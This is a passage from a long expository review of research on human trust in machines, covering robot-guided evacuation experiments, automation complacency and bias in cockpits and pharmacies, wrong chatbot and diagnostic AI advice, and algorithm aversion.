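A larger physical study has since confirmed that people follow guide robots. In *Characterizing evacuee behavior during a robot-guided evacuation*, Nayyar and colleagues (2023) set off an unexpected smoke alarm during an experiment, and a robot offered to lead participants to a distant, less familiar exit. They report that 95.28 percent of the 112 participants followed it. That percentage is not possible with 112 people, but it matches 101 out of 106, so the researchers probably left a few participants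 out of the calculation.

This makes it unlikely that the willingness to follow was peculiar to the first 26 volunteers. But Nayyar and colleagues compared individuals with groups and one robot design with another, not robots that had failed with robots that hadn't. Their result therefore supports the 2016 finding that people will follow a robot to an unfamiliar exit, but doesn't show how readily they overlook its mistakes.

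People follow robots much less when there is a crowd to follow instead. *Modeling Evacuee Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that people in earlier simulations often went with the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. In one simulation, a robot made mistakes on the way to a meeting room. When the emergency began, it pointed one way while computer-controlled characters ran another, and about 78 percent of participants followed the characters. More people followed the robot if it gave an explanation, even an uninformative one, so an explanation can make people rely on a robot more without giving them a better reason to do so.

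*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) points out that real evacuees tend to form calm, orderly crowds, contrary to popular belief. In most fires in occupied buildings, people would therefore have someone else to follow, whereas participants in the 2016 experiment had mainly the robot. A physical robot might still draw people away from a crowd more often than a virtual one did, since people were much more likely to keep following the physical robot after it made a mistake.

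People also differ in how consistently they follow a robot. In an early simulation by Robinette and Howard, described in *Trust in Emergency Evacuation Robots*, 15 volunteers each went through seven scenarios, and only a third followed the robot in every scenario that had one. An average rate of following can therefore combine people who always follow the robot with people who decide each time.

Progress has been slow partly because convincing emergencies are hard to stage and ethics boards rightly forbid real danger. In *Using Virtual Reality to Simulate Human-Robot Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2022), Wagner's group acknowledges that the physical experiments left many factors unexplored and proposes virtual reality as a compromise, since it would be more immersive than a maze on a laptop and allow dangers that a hallway experiment can't include.

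Robot designers are already acting on the 2016 result. *Beyond Collision Avoidance* (2026) lists overtrust, along with legal liability and ethical concerns, among the reasons to stop giving robots authority in emergencies and design them to keep out of people's way. It also acknowledges that robot guides can help people who are disoriented. Designing robots never to guide anyone keeps them from leading people into danger, but it also removes that help.

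### Odd requests and locked doors

People also comply with robots that seem unreliable outside emergencies. In the experiment by Maha Salem and colleagues (2015) mentioned earlier, erratic behaviour lowered people's opinion of a robot but not their willingness to carry out its requests. Similarly, people in the bonus maze kept using a robot they had stopped trusting. Both suggest that a failure can damage trust without much reducing reliance when complying seems to have little downside.

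Wagner and colleagues describe a riskier experiment in which Serena Booth and colleagues (2017) placed a robot outside the locked door of a university dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Groups let it in about 70 percent of the time. When the robot posed as a food delivery, people on their own let it in about 80 percent of the time. Fifteen people said they had thought it might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them had let it in anyway.

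This study avoids the main weakness of the staged fire. The students did not know they were in an experiment, so they can't have opened the door to please a researcher. They had also recently been warned about security.

But opening the door is weak evidence of trust. Someone who suspects a bomb and still opens the door isn't expecting the robot to help her reach a goal, and she may just find it awkward to refuse. The interviews took place afterwards, so some of the 15 may not have thought seriously about a bomb until then. We would also need to know how often students let in a stranger carrying a pizza. If they do so 80 percent of the time, the problem is dormitory security and has little to do with robots.

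### Was following the robot a mistake?

The 26 people in the main experiment made no mistake if we judge by the outcome, because the robot pointed them to a real exit. Under the definitions in the previous section, people over-rely on a system only when they follow wrong advice, and the robot gave wrong advice about the way out only in the dark-room test. To criticise the other participants, we have to argue that following the robot was a poor decision given what they knew.

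Aroyo and colleagues quote Wagner's definition of overtrust, which depends on whether a person underestimates the risk of relying on the robot. Wagner and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying each possible loss by its probability and adding the results.

Suppose a woman opens the conference room door and sees smoke. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance that fire has blocked the way she came in and a 10 percent chance that the robot is wrong. If either mistake would do her 100 units of harm, the expected harm is 20 for going back and 10 for following the robot, so following is reasonable even if the robot turns out to be wrong. But if a wrong turn in an unfamiliar part of the building would be three times as harmful as finding the old route blocked, the expected harm of following is 30, and she should go back.

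Her estimate should also change if she has watched the robot get lost. Suppose that one guide robot in ten is unreliable. An unreliable robot gets lost half the time and, independently, points to a wrong exit half the time, while a reliable one makes each mistake only 5 percent of the time. Before she has seen the robot do anything, the chance that it will point the wrong way is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05, or 9.5 percent. After it gets lost, the chance that it is unreliable is

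(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.53

and the chance that it is pointing the wrong way rises to about 29 percent. If both mistakes are equally harmful and the old route has a 20 percent chance of being blocked, she should now ignore the robot. On these numbers, the participants whom the robot had guided well were right to follow it, and those who had seen it get lost were wrong.

But if she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the old route is blocked, following the robot is the better bet for both groups. That estimate wouldn't be foolish, because the smoke was in the hallway the participants had entered through. We can't tell from a person's choice of exit which of these estimates she had in mind, so the choice alone doesn't show that she overtrusted the robot.

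People who felt safe because they were in a university experiment weren't underestimating the danger either, since there was none. They could follow a robot they thought unreliable without risk.

The best argument that participants did overtrust the robot is that they may have overestimated what it knew. Wagner told Georgia Tech that people seem to believe such robots know more about the world than they really do. A guide robot in a real building might plausibly receive data from smoke detectors in every corridor. If participants assumed this one did, they were wrong, because a hidden researcher was steering it. They had some excuse, since the researchers had built it to look like an emergency guide.

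The two people who followed the robot towards the dark, blocked room are harder to defend, because they could see that its advice was bad. The five who followed it after hearing that it had broken down also had a specific warning, though they may have thought that somebody had repaired it. These seven people are the clearest cases of misplaced reliance in the series.

Even those seven may not show anything specific to robots. *Learning Evacuee Models from Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* (2023) notes that most people comply closely with directions during an emergency. Many of the same students might also have followed a man in a safety vest who had got lost on the way to the conference room and then stood in the smoke, pointing to the back exit. The 2016 experiment had no group with a human guide and none with only a lighted arrow, so it can't show whether people trusted the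 robot more than they would trust any official-looking source of directions. If they would have obeyed the man just as readily, teaching people to be warier of robots would leave most of the problem unsolved.

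## Why people stop checking a machine

Most people who rely on a machine know it much better than the people in Robinette's smoky hallway knew the robot they had just encountered. A hospital pharmacist who approves the prescriptions a machine prepares may have worked with it for months, and it has nearly always been right. Each check takes effort and rarely turns up an error. Her attention shifts to her other work, and she misses the error when the machine gets a dose wrong.

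### How the payoff to checking falls

Checking another prescription is worthwhile if *e* × *c* × *L* is greater than *k*, where *e* is the machine's error rate, *c* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the harm that catching it prevents, and *k* is the time and effort the check takes. As the machine improves, *e* falls and the other three may stay the same.

Say that a check takes the pharmacist one minute and catches 90 percent of errors, and that she also wrongly objects to 5 percent of correct prescriptions:

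| Machine's accuracy | 80 percent | 97 percent | 99.9 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in 1,000 prescriptions | 200 | 30 | 1 |
| Minutes of checking per error caught | 6 | 37 | 1,111 |
| Chance that her objection is right | 82 percent | 36 percent | 2 percent |

With the best machine, she has to check for more than 18 hours, on average, to catch one error. That is worthwhile if the error would have killed someone, but she sees little sign of this in her daily work. If she checks 500 prescriptions in a row, there is a 64 percent chance that she will catch nothing.

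The last row of the table shows one reason the remaining errors are harder to catch. If something looks wrong to her when the machine is 80 percent accurate, it probably is. At 99.9 percent accuracy, 98 percent of her objections are mistaken, and she learns to doubt them. If she notices the one real error, she may reasonably decide she has misread the label. She also sees too few errors to learn what they look like. Designers tend to fix the obvious ones first, so the rest probably look more like correct prescriptions. Her 90 percent catch rate is therefore unlikely to last.

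Checking less isn't always a mistake. Three errors in 1,000 get past her when she checks everything from the 97 percent accurate machine, but only one does when she checks nothing from the 99.9 percent accurate machine, so patients are safer with the second. Complacency does harm when people check less than the machine's reliability and the possible damage justify.

### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman, who later helped define misuse and disuse, ran the experiments that first measured how complacency harms performance. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions and missed some of them. The share of malfunctions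 it caught stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between the two levels every ten minutes for others.

After about 20 minutes, people with the constant routine were substantially worse at noticing the malfunctions it missed. But when monitoring was their only task, people noticed these malfunctions efficiently, however reliable the routine was. So people in the full simulation most likely missed them because they were attending to the steering and the fuel.

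The benefit of checking explains only part of this result. Parasuraman and colleagues included routines with constantly low reliability as well as constantly high reliability, so people may become less watchful with a consistent machine even if it is mediocre. When a routine's reliability keeps changing, people have a reason to keep checking.

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed later experiments and also concluded that complacency arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found it in both experts and novices, and simple practice did not eliminate it. This suggests that a busy professional, or a driver using automated driving, is not a dependable backup.

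Alberdi and colleagues (2009) object to calling such lapses "over-reliance". They argue that the word misrepresents the causes and leads organisations to favour training and new procedures, which address only some of those causes. The 1993 experiments support this objection. Someone who looks away from a gauge because she has to steer may never have decided to rely on the automation.

### Doing nothing and doing the wrong thing

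A person makes an *error of omission* when she fails to act on a problem because the machine didn't flag it. She makes an *error of commission* when she follows the machine's wrong advice without checking it, or despite contrary evidence. Automation bias can produce both, but the 1993 experiments tested only something like errors of omission.

In 1999 Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment that tested both. *Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA on this research, describes the set-up. Eighty students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They had to press a button when a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a marked point, which happened 100 times over eight trials.

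Half of the students also had an automated aid that was meant to announce each event and tell them what to do. It stayed silent on six events and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The experimenters had told the students that the aid was not completely reliable but that the gauges and map were always right.

When the aid stayed silent, the students who had it missed an average of 2.44 of the six events, or 41 percent. Students without the aid missed 0.18, or 3 percent. This is strong evidence that the aid caused the omissions, since both groups faced the same events on the same display. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions, or 65 percent. Only one of them followed none, and 23 percent followed all six. The unaided students had no instructions to follow, so there is no comparable figure for them.

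These error rates are the best-known result of the experiment, but the students with the aid did better overall. They responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for the unaided group. They got about 11 more right than the unaided group on the 88 events that the aid handled correctly, and about six fewer on the 12 where it failed. The aid would have done net harm only if an error on those 12 events had been at least 1.8 times as serious as an error on the others. That might well be true in a real cockpit, where the automation could miss an engine fire.

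The aid announced 94 percent of events, but the students guessed 81 percent on average, so by the standard of calibration they undertrusted it. They still obeyed most of its wrong instructions, which means automation bias doesn't have to come from overtrust. Their opinions did matter somewhat, because students who thought the aid gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them.

A better predictor was whether students agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility. Agreement correlated with omissions at 0.44 and with commissions at 0.66, although students answered the question afterwards and may have been explaining their behaviour to themselves. In an interview for Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka compared this to "social loafing", the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, with the computer as a member of the group.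 She also suggested that people save effort where they can and treat the computer as an authority.

If people loaf when they share a task with a computer, adding a second person might not help. Skitka tested this with 48 students working alone and 48 pairs, and the pairs made as many errors of both kinds as the students working alone. The co-pilot in each pair had to solve 75 multiplication problems as well as watch the display, so here too tasks competed for attention. Telling students that they must verify the aid's instructions made no clear difference, nor did adding the word "Verify" to each instruction.

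Teaching students about the two kinds of error reduced errors of commission from 3.84 out of six with normal training to 2.59, but had no effect on omissions. This is probably because a wrong instruction gives people something to check, whereas nothing prompts them to look when an alert is missing.

Professional pilots did no better in one simulation that Aviation Today describes. Their display falsely reported an engine fire, and virtually all of them shut the engine down, although the experimenters had reminded them beforehand of five other signs they could check. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots wrote that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that it would be safer to leave the engine running without other signs.

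### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

Someone who asks a chatbot a factual question has her own memory, rather than a row of gauges, to compare with its answer. Part of checking is asking herself whether she knows enough to answer at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects this step in five experiments with 3,132 people.

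The researchers asked participants six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*, and let them decline to answer any of them. Some participants could ask a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, for help. The researchers had chosen details unlikely to appear in online text, and the model was nearly always wrong about them.

In the first experiment, people without the model declined to answer 36 percent of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 6 percent. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the researchers repeated the experiment with prerecorded wrong answers. The rates were then 44 and 3 percent.

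This may have been because nothing was at stake, so in the next three experiments the researchers paid some participants 10 cents for each right answer, took away 10 cents for each wrong one and gave nothing for "I don't know". They mentioned the payment once in experiment 2 and before every question in experiments 3 and 4. In experiment 4, participants saw the advice without asking for it.

| Experiment | Paid for accuracy | Declined, without AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
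|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the wrong advice answered more questions but got fewer right, so some of them must have given up correct answers they would otherwise have reached. They were also much more confident. In experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence, unpaid participants rated theirs at 29.6 out of 100 without the model and 75.9 with it.

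Unpaid participants lost nothing by guessing, so they had no strong reason to decline to answer. Paid participants did have a reason, because under the payment rule an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. In experiment 3, people without the model lost about half a cent per question on average, and people with it lost 6 cents, so both groups would have done better by answering nothing.

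Marcoccia and colleagues argue that because the advice was wrong, following it can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool. But the participants didn't know it was wrong. Fok and Weld judge reliance by whether a person should have expected the machine to do better than she would, and by that standard many of the participants may have behaved reasonably. People who use chatbots are used to getting right answers, and the researchers found that three newer models often answered all but the hardest of these questions correctly.

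Experiments that give people deliberately wrong advice can show how far people can be misled, but not whether having the machine makes them worse off in normal use. The results for unpaid participants suggest that a machine would need little accuracy to help. Pooled across the experiments, they got 27.5 percent of answers right alone and 9.2 percent with the wrong advice. If they had adopted the advice on 80 percent of questions whatever its quality, access to the model would have raised their score once it was right on more than about 23 percent of questions. Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people give up saying "I don't know" as readily when the advice is usually right.

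In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 1,372 people an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short problems that each have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI system that was secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. Psychologists often divide reasoning into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Shaw and Nave add AI as a "System 3" and use the term *cognitive surrender* for adopting its output with minimal scrutiny, so that it overrides both intuition and deliberation.

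Participants accepted wrong AI answers 80 percent of the time, according to The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*. Marcoccia and colleagues summarise the results as showing that people who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate but more confident, and that neither payment nor time pressure removed the pattern.

Cognitive surrender is close to automation bias as Mosier and Skitka describe it, a way of saving effort. The newer experiments also found that people became more confident, which matters because a person who feels sure has no reason to go back and check. The experiments don't establish how often people surrender in daily life, because someone doing logic puzzles for an experimenter has less to lose from a wrong answer than someone doing her taxes.

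### Doctors and wrong advice

Doctors have both expertise and a strong reason to be right. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most of them with more than 15 years of experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates on the same images with the help of a working AI system. The system was highly accurate on about half the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

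Laboratories need a sample to contain at least 25 percent tumour cells for one kind of DNA test, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of that threshold. In 38 of the 560 assisted estimates, or 7 percent, an expert who had been right alone followed the AI to the wrong side. In another 29, an expert who had been wrong alone got it right after correct advice. The experts' estimates still became more accurate on average, with the typical error falling from about 14 percentage points to 12.

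The 7 percent is a share of all the assisted estimates. An over-reliance rate would be higher, because it counts only the cases in which the expert was right and the machine was wrong. No group made both sets of estimates without AI, so the AI may not have caused all 38 reversals. An expert who looks at an image twice, two weeks apart, may well say 27 percent once and 23 percent the next time even without AI. Practice may also account for some of the improvement.

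Half of the estimates had a 10-second countdown. Experts overturned a correct judgement 19 times with the countdown and 19 times without it, but they relied more on the AI's figure when timed. In the cases where they overturned a correct judgement, they missed the true value by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it. Each average comes from only 19 cases.

Wrong advice from a language model also seems to mislead doctors who have training in AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in which 22 physicians received error-free recommendations and another 22 received recommendations, some of which had planted errors. Diagnostic accuracy was 84.9 percent in the first group and 73.3 percent in the second. Because both groups had advice, the gap reflects both the harm of being misled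 and the loss of good advice. It doesn't show that the second group did worse than it would have without any advice.

In each of these studies, the doctors had to judge individual cases. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked whether doctors would notice that a system was wrong if they could see the results of their own decisions. In two experiments, 223 physicians treated imaginary patients for an imaginary disease. An AI system had labelled each patient as having high or low sensitivity to a new drug, but the labels were meaningless.

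In the first experiment, 105 physicians each saw 60 patients, half of them labelled "highly sensitive". For each patient, they decided whether to give the drug and then learned whether the patient had recovered. Whatever the label, 70 percent of patients recovered with the drug and 20 percent without it. The physicians gave it to 89 percent of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56 percent of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" patients and 51 for the others. The correct rating for both was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates.

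The physicians' treatment choices made the labels look right. At those treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients would recover, compared with about 14 of the 30 others, because fewer of the others got the drug. A physician who compared only the treated patients would have seen about the same recovery rate in both groups. But she would have had to separate treated from untreated patients in her head, and she had left only about three "highly sensitive" patients untreated, too few to show how such patients did without the drug. In the second experiment, the drug had no effect, and the physicians didn't realise it.

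Checking can therefore fail even when people see the outcome of every case. If they act on the machine's output, they don't see what would have happened otherwise, and seeing more cases doesn't fix this. Going by the recovery rates, between six and seven fewer patients recovered per physician, on average, because physicians withheld the drug from patients labeled "lowly sensitive".

The experiment doesn't show that the physicians deferred to AI in particular, because no group saw the same labels from a human colleague. Vinas and colleagues had earlier found a similar pattern among ordinary internet users without presenting the labels as the work of AI. Neither the physicians' views of the AI's reliability nor their feelings about AI in general predicted how much the labels influenced whom they treated. Following the labels at the start was sensible, since the physicians had no other information,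 but they were wrong to keep believing the labels after evidence from dozens of patients had contradicted them.

### Who keeps checking

Experience seems to help a little. Among the pathology experts, reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-level scale of experience, where a reliance of 0 means ignoring the AI and 1 means adopting its figure. The predicted difference between experts with under 5 years in the field and those with over 15 is therefore 0.18. This estimate is rough, because only two of the 28 experts had under 5 years. It is consistent with the finding that experts become complacent, since a person can rely on a machine less than a beginner does and still miss its failures.

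Experts who were more confident in their unaided estimates also relied on the AI less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point scale, which is barely distinguishable from no effect. Each additional point of confidence in their assisted estimates was associated with 0.08 more reliance. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling sure with AI support may deepen dependence on it. It is equally possible that people feel surer after agreeing with the machine, as the participants in the film experiments seem to have done.

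The experts as a group gave less weight to the AI's figures when these were poor, but they never managed to disregard them completely.

Paying people for accuracy also makes them more sceptical of a machine's advice. In experiment 3 of the film study, participants consulted the model on 4.53 of the six questions when they were paid for accuracy and on 5.27 when they weren't. In all three experiments with payment, participants with access to the model got more answers right if they were paid. But the advice was nearly always wrong, so anything that made people ignore it would have raised their scores. We can't tell from these results whether payment also made people better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

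Payment helped, but the paid participants with the model were still right only about half as often as people without it. The sums were small, and a surgeon or a pilot has far more at stake, though the pilots who shut down their engines had good reason to take a simulated fire seriously. Marcoccia and colleagues cite an earlier study by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in which people made fewer errors of commission when they were held accountable for accuracy. Accountability may work better than a 10-cent bonus because people remain accountable during the long stretches when the machine is right and checking earns them nothing.

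## Why people reject algorithms that outperform them

People tend to keep relying on a machine until they notice its mistakes, and then they may abandon it even if they make more mistakes on their own. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gives the example of a driver who leaves her usual route to avoid traffic and gets to work 20 minutes late. She will probably shrug it off, but if her GPS had sent her on the same detour, she might be reluctant to follow its directions again. The paper calls this reluctance algorithm aversion and reports five experiments testing whether seeing an algorithm make mistakes causes it.

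### Betting on a model or a person

In the first experiment, 361 people played an admissions officer at a business school. They read the files of real past applicants, which included test scores, essay quality and work experience, and predicted each student's percentile for success among their classmates. Success was a mix of grades, the respect of fellow students, the prestige of the student's employer after graduation, and later promotions and raises. A statistical model also made predictions from the same information.

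The researchers divided the participants into four groups. One made 15 practice predictions and learned the true result after each. Another saw 15 of the model's predictions with the true results. A third made their own predictions and also saw the model's. The fourth had no practice.

All participants then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more students, and the choice applied to all ten. Each prediction within five percentiles of the student's actual result earned $1.

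In two online experiments, people ranked US states by number of departing airline passengers, a task at which the model was about twice as accurate as they were. Participants could earn up to $1 for a single prediction. In another experiment, people did the admissions task but chose between the model and a stranger who had taken part in the first experiment.

| Task | Participants | Alternative to the model | Model's average error | Human's average error | Fall in share choosing the model |
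|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 361 | Own predictions | 22.1 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 41 points |
| Airlines | 410 | Own predictions | 4.5 ranks | 8.9 ranks | 13 points |
| Airlines, repeated | 1,036 | Own predictions | 4.3 ranks | 8.3 ranks | 16 points |
| Students | 354 | A stranger's predictions | 22.0 percentiles | 26.6 percentiles | 24 points |

The last column compares people who had seen both forecasters with people who had not seen the model. Its figures are calculated backwards from the published test statistics. They are upper limits, and the true values are at most four points lower if between 30 and 70 percent of people chose the model overall. In the airline task, 54 percent of people with no practice chose the model, compared with 42 percent of those who had seen both forecasters.

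Seeing a human's mistakes, by contrast, did not significantly reduce people's willingness to bet on the human. This preference cost them money, since the model's predictions would have earned participants in the first experiment an average of $1.78, compared with $1.38 for their own.

Across all five experiments, 741 people saw both forecasters, and the model was more accurate during practice for 610 of them, or 82 percent. Even these 610 were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it perform, although in the smaller airline experiment this difference could easily have been due to chance. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline experiment with more people because they had found weaker results in some earlier studies.

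### Better judges of the model, but not of themselves

Seeing the model's results made people's opinion of it more accurate. In the first experiment, people with no practice guessed that the model would come within five percentiles of the truth 47 percent of the time. The true rate, inferred from its earnings, was about 18 percent. People who had seen both forecasters' results guessed 37 percent, which was still too high. Yet they were less likely to choose the model, even though it was the better forecaster.

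The larger problem was that people overestimated their own accuracy. Those who had seen both forecasters guessed that their own predictions came within five percentiles 32 percent of the time, but participants' true rate was about 14 percent. On average, they still thought the model was slightly better than they were, but the difference was too small to persuade most of them to use it.

Confidence ratings followed a similar pattern. People who had not seen the model perform were more confident in it than in the human, while those who had seen it were about equally confident in both. Most people who were equally confident in both chose the human. People seem to have treated human judgement as the default and switched only if they were convinced that the model was better.

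Falling confidence only partly explains why people reject a model. Among people who were less confident in the model than in the human, those who had seen the model perform were especially unlikely to choose it. Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that a confidence rating may not fully capture how much people dislike a model they have seen fail.

### Five proposed causes

Burton, Stein and Jensen (2020), in *A Systematic Review of Algorithm Aversion in Augmented Decision Making*, examined 61 peer-reviewed articles published between 1950 and 2018 for causes of algorithm aversion and ways to remedy it. The articles span multiple disciplines, and some appeared long before the term "algorithm aversion" existed. They grouped the findings into five themes: expectations and expertise, decision autonomy, incentivization, cognitive compatibility, and divergent rationalities.

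People may reject an algorithm because they expected too much of it. In the larger airline experiment, participants with no practice thought the model would rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right, but it got only six right. An obvious remedy is to teach people how often even a good algorithm errs. People may also believe that an algorithm will keep making the same mistake, and participants in the 2015 experiments rated humans as better at learning from mistakes. *Watch Me Improve* (2021) reports that people relied equally on human and algorithmic advisors they had no experience with, but treated the two differently after seeing them err. Showing people that the advisor could learn offset this effect.

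Experts may also overestimate their own judgment. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 experiment by Arkes, Dawes and Christensen in which people who knew more about a subject relied less on a formula and did worse as a result. Training people in a field might therefore make them less willing to use a good algorithm, unless they also learn how their record compares with the algorithm's.

People may reject an algorithm because they want some control over the decision, and a fully automatic system gives them none. The usual remedy is to keep a person involved, for example by letting them adjust the algorithm's forecast. AIhub's *benefits and control influence the acceptance of automated decision making* (2023) describes a study by Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen, who concluded that people's acceptance of automated decisions depended on the benefits and on how much control they kept, rather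 than on whether a human or a machine decided.

**Incentivization.** An employee on a fixed salary may gain nothing by using a more accurate algorithm, especially if it takes effort to learn. Her employer could reward accuracy, but the second of the 2015 experiments suggests that the effect depends on how accuracy is rewarded. All 206 participants saw both forecasters, and the researchers paid each participant for either coming within five percentiles, coming within 20 percentiles, or keeping their average error low. People with the 20-percentile target were the least likely to choose the model. The easier target made them more confident in their own predictions without changing their confidence in the model's.

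**Cognitive compatibility.** An algorithm may reach its answer in a way that clashes with how its user thinks. A loan officer who looks for a story that explains an applicant's debts may not know what to do with a weighted sum of 40 variables. Designers could explain the result or make the algorithm work more the way its users think. Kotzian, Weißenberger and Prinz (2025), in *Not So Averse After All*, found that explaining a forecast made business practitioners slightly more willing to use it, but the effect was much the same for human forecasts, so the lack of an explanation was not a problem peculiar to algorithms. Some of the clash may have little to do with reasoning. In *Understanding algorithm aversion* (2017), people said they had much more in common with human advisors than with automated ones, although they had no relationship with either.

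**Divergent rationalities.** A person and an algorithm's designer may disagree about what makes a decision good. Suppose a model's forecasts are always 4 points off, while a manager's are exactly right 30 percent of the time and 10 points off otherwise. The manager's average error is 7 points, so the model is better by the usual standard. But if only an exact forecast is useful, she should use her own. The remedy is to design and judge the algorithm by its users' actual goal.

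Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* describes research by Dietvorst and Soaham Bharti suggesting that many people accept a higher risk of very bad human forecasts in return for a better chance of very good ones. But this can't explain the airline results, because participants in the larger experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right. Even among people who believed this, 55 percent of those who had seen the model perform chose it, compared with 63 percent of those who had not.

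People's performance goals might explain more of their resistance to algorithms. Chicago Booth also reports a study in which people who had learned that an algorithm usually missed their goal stuck with human forecasts, even when they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst argues that people judge the algorithm against their target when they should compare it with the human alternative.

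### How the causes depend on each other

Burton and colleagues stress that their themes overlap, and the experiments support this. The easy payment target was an incentive, but it changed people's choices by making them more confident in their own ability. Control also affects expectations. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, people who could modify an algorithm's forecasts were more likely to believe that it was superior. Explanations might even backfire because, as Dietvorst and colleagues point out, transparency may make it obvious that an algorithm will err.

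A remedy aimed at one cause of algorithm aversion may work through another, or make another worse. Suppose a hospital lets its doctors override a diagnostic model, and they begin to use the model more. They may value the control itself, think better of the model, or feel safer from blame. An experiment that changes only the power to override wouldn't show which of these explains the change, and the hospital would need to know that to judge whether training would have worked as well.

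Burton and colleagues concluded that the field needs to integrate its theories, and proposed questions for experiments. Two that follow from the overlap between those theories are whether teaching people about error rates helps when they can't control the result, and whether paying for accuracy helps people who already overrate themselves.

*Do People Recover from Algorithm Aversion?* (Leffrang, Bösch and Müller, 2023) uses expectation-confirmation theory, in which people compare a system's performance with their expectations and revise their beliefs accordingly. If people expect an algorithm to be nearly perfect, a mistake should disappoint them more than the same mistake by a person. The theory also implies that people could regain trust as they see the algorithm do well, so an experiment with a single choice might make the aversion look more permanent than it is.

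### Tasks and social settings

Mahmud, Islam and colleagues (2022), in *What influences algorithmic decision-making?*, reviewed 80 empirical studies that they found by searching seven databases and following up references. They grouped the influences by where they arise (in the algorithm, the individual, the task, or at a higher level, such as wider society), whereas Burton and colleagues had grouped their articles by why people reject algorithms. Mahmud and colleagues found extensive research on algorithms and individuals but very little on tasks or higher-level influences.

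Because of this gap, we can't use a personality survey and a test of the software to predict whether someone would let it choose her dinner but not read her brain scan. We also can't predict whether she would behave differently in a workplace where everyone else uses it.

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, studied how algorithm aversion depends on the task. They asked 143 students in Germany to imagine running a business and to choose whether an algorithm or human experts would provide its service. They told the students that the algorithm had a 70 percent chance of success and the experts 60 percent, and paid them €4 if the service succeeded. Success was decided by drawing a card from a pack whose proportion of winning cards matched those odds.

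Each student saw one of six services. Three could have serious consequences: driving passengers, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The others were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. Overall, 39 percent of students chose the experts, including 49 percent for the serious tasks and 29 percent for the others. Students were therefore more likely to choose the option with worse odds when a real failure would do more harm.

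The services differed in other ways too. The students may have known that computers already forecast the weather well and doubted that they drive as well, regardless of the odds the researchers gave. Filiz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not vary the seriousness within a single task. Comparing scans for minor and life-threatening conditions, for example, would better test whether seriousness itself puts people off algorithms.

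### Is it irrational to reject a better algorithm?

The answer depends partly on what counts as algorithm aversion. According to the German research institute bidt, researchers widened the term after 2015, from abandoning an algorithm after seeing it err to any biased assessment of algorithms compared with humans. In *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, Sunstein and Gaffe (2024) distinguish three cases in which people prefer a human to an algorithm. They call the preference an apparent mistake when the algorithm is better, a possible mistake when nobody knows which is better, and apparently no mistake when the human is better.

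Someone may reasonably reject an algorithm with a better average record if she has relevant information that it lacks, as in Meehl's example of the professor with the broken leg. This did not apply to the participants in the 2015 experiments, who saw the same information the model used.

People also reject algorithms to avoid blame. Dietvorst and colleagues cite research showing that people judge professionals more harshly for seeking advice from an algorithm than from a person. Suppose a doctor misdiagnoses 10 patients in 100 on her own and would misdiagnose 8 if she followed an algorithm. If an ordinary mistake damages her reputation by 2 units and a mistake made by following a computer damages it by 3, her expected loss is 20 units on her own and 24 with the algorithm. It is in her interest to ignore the algorithm, even though two more patients get the wrong diagnosis. Lecturing her about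 accuracy won't fix this, because the problem is how her employer and patients assign blame.

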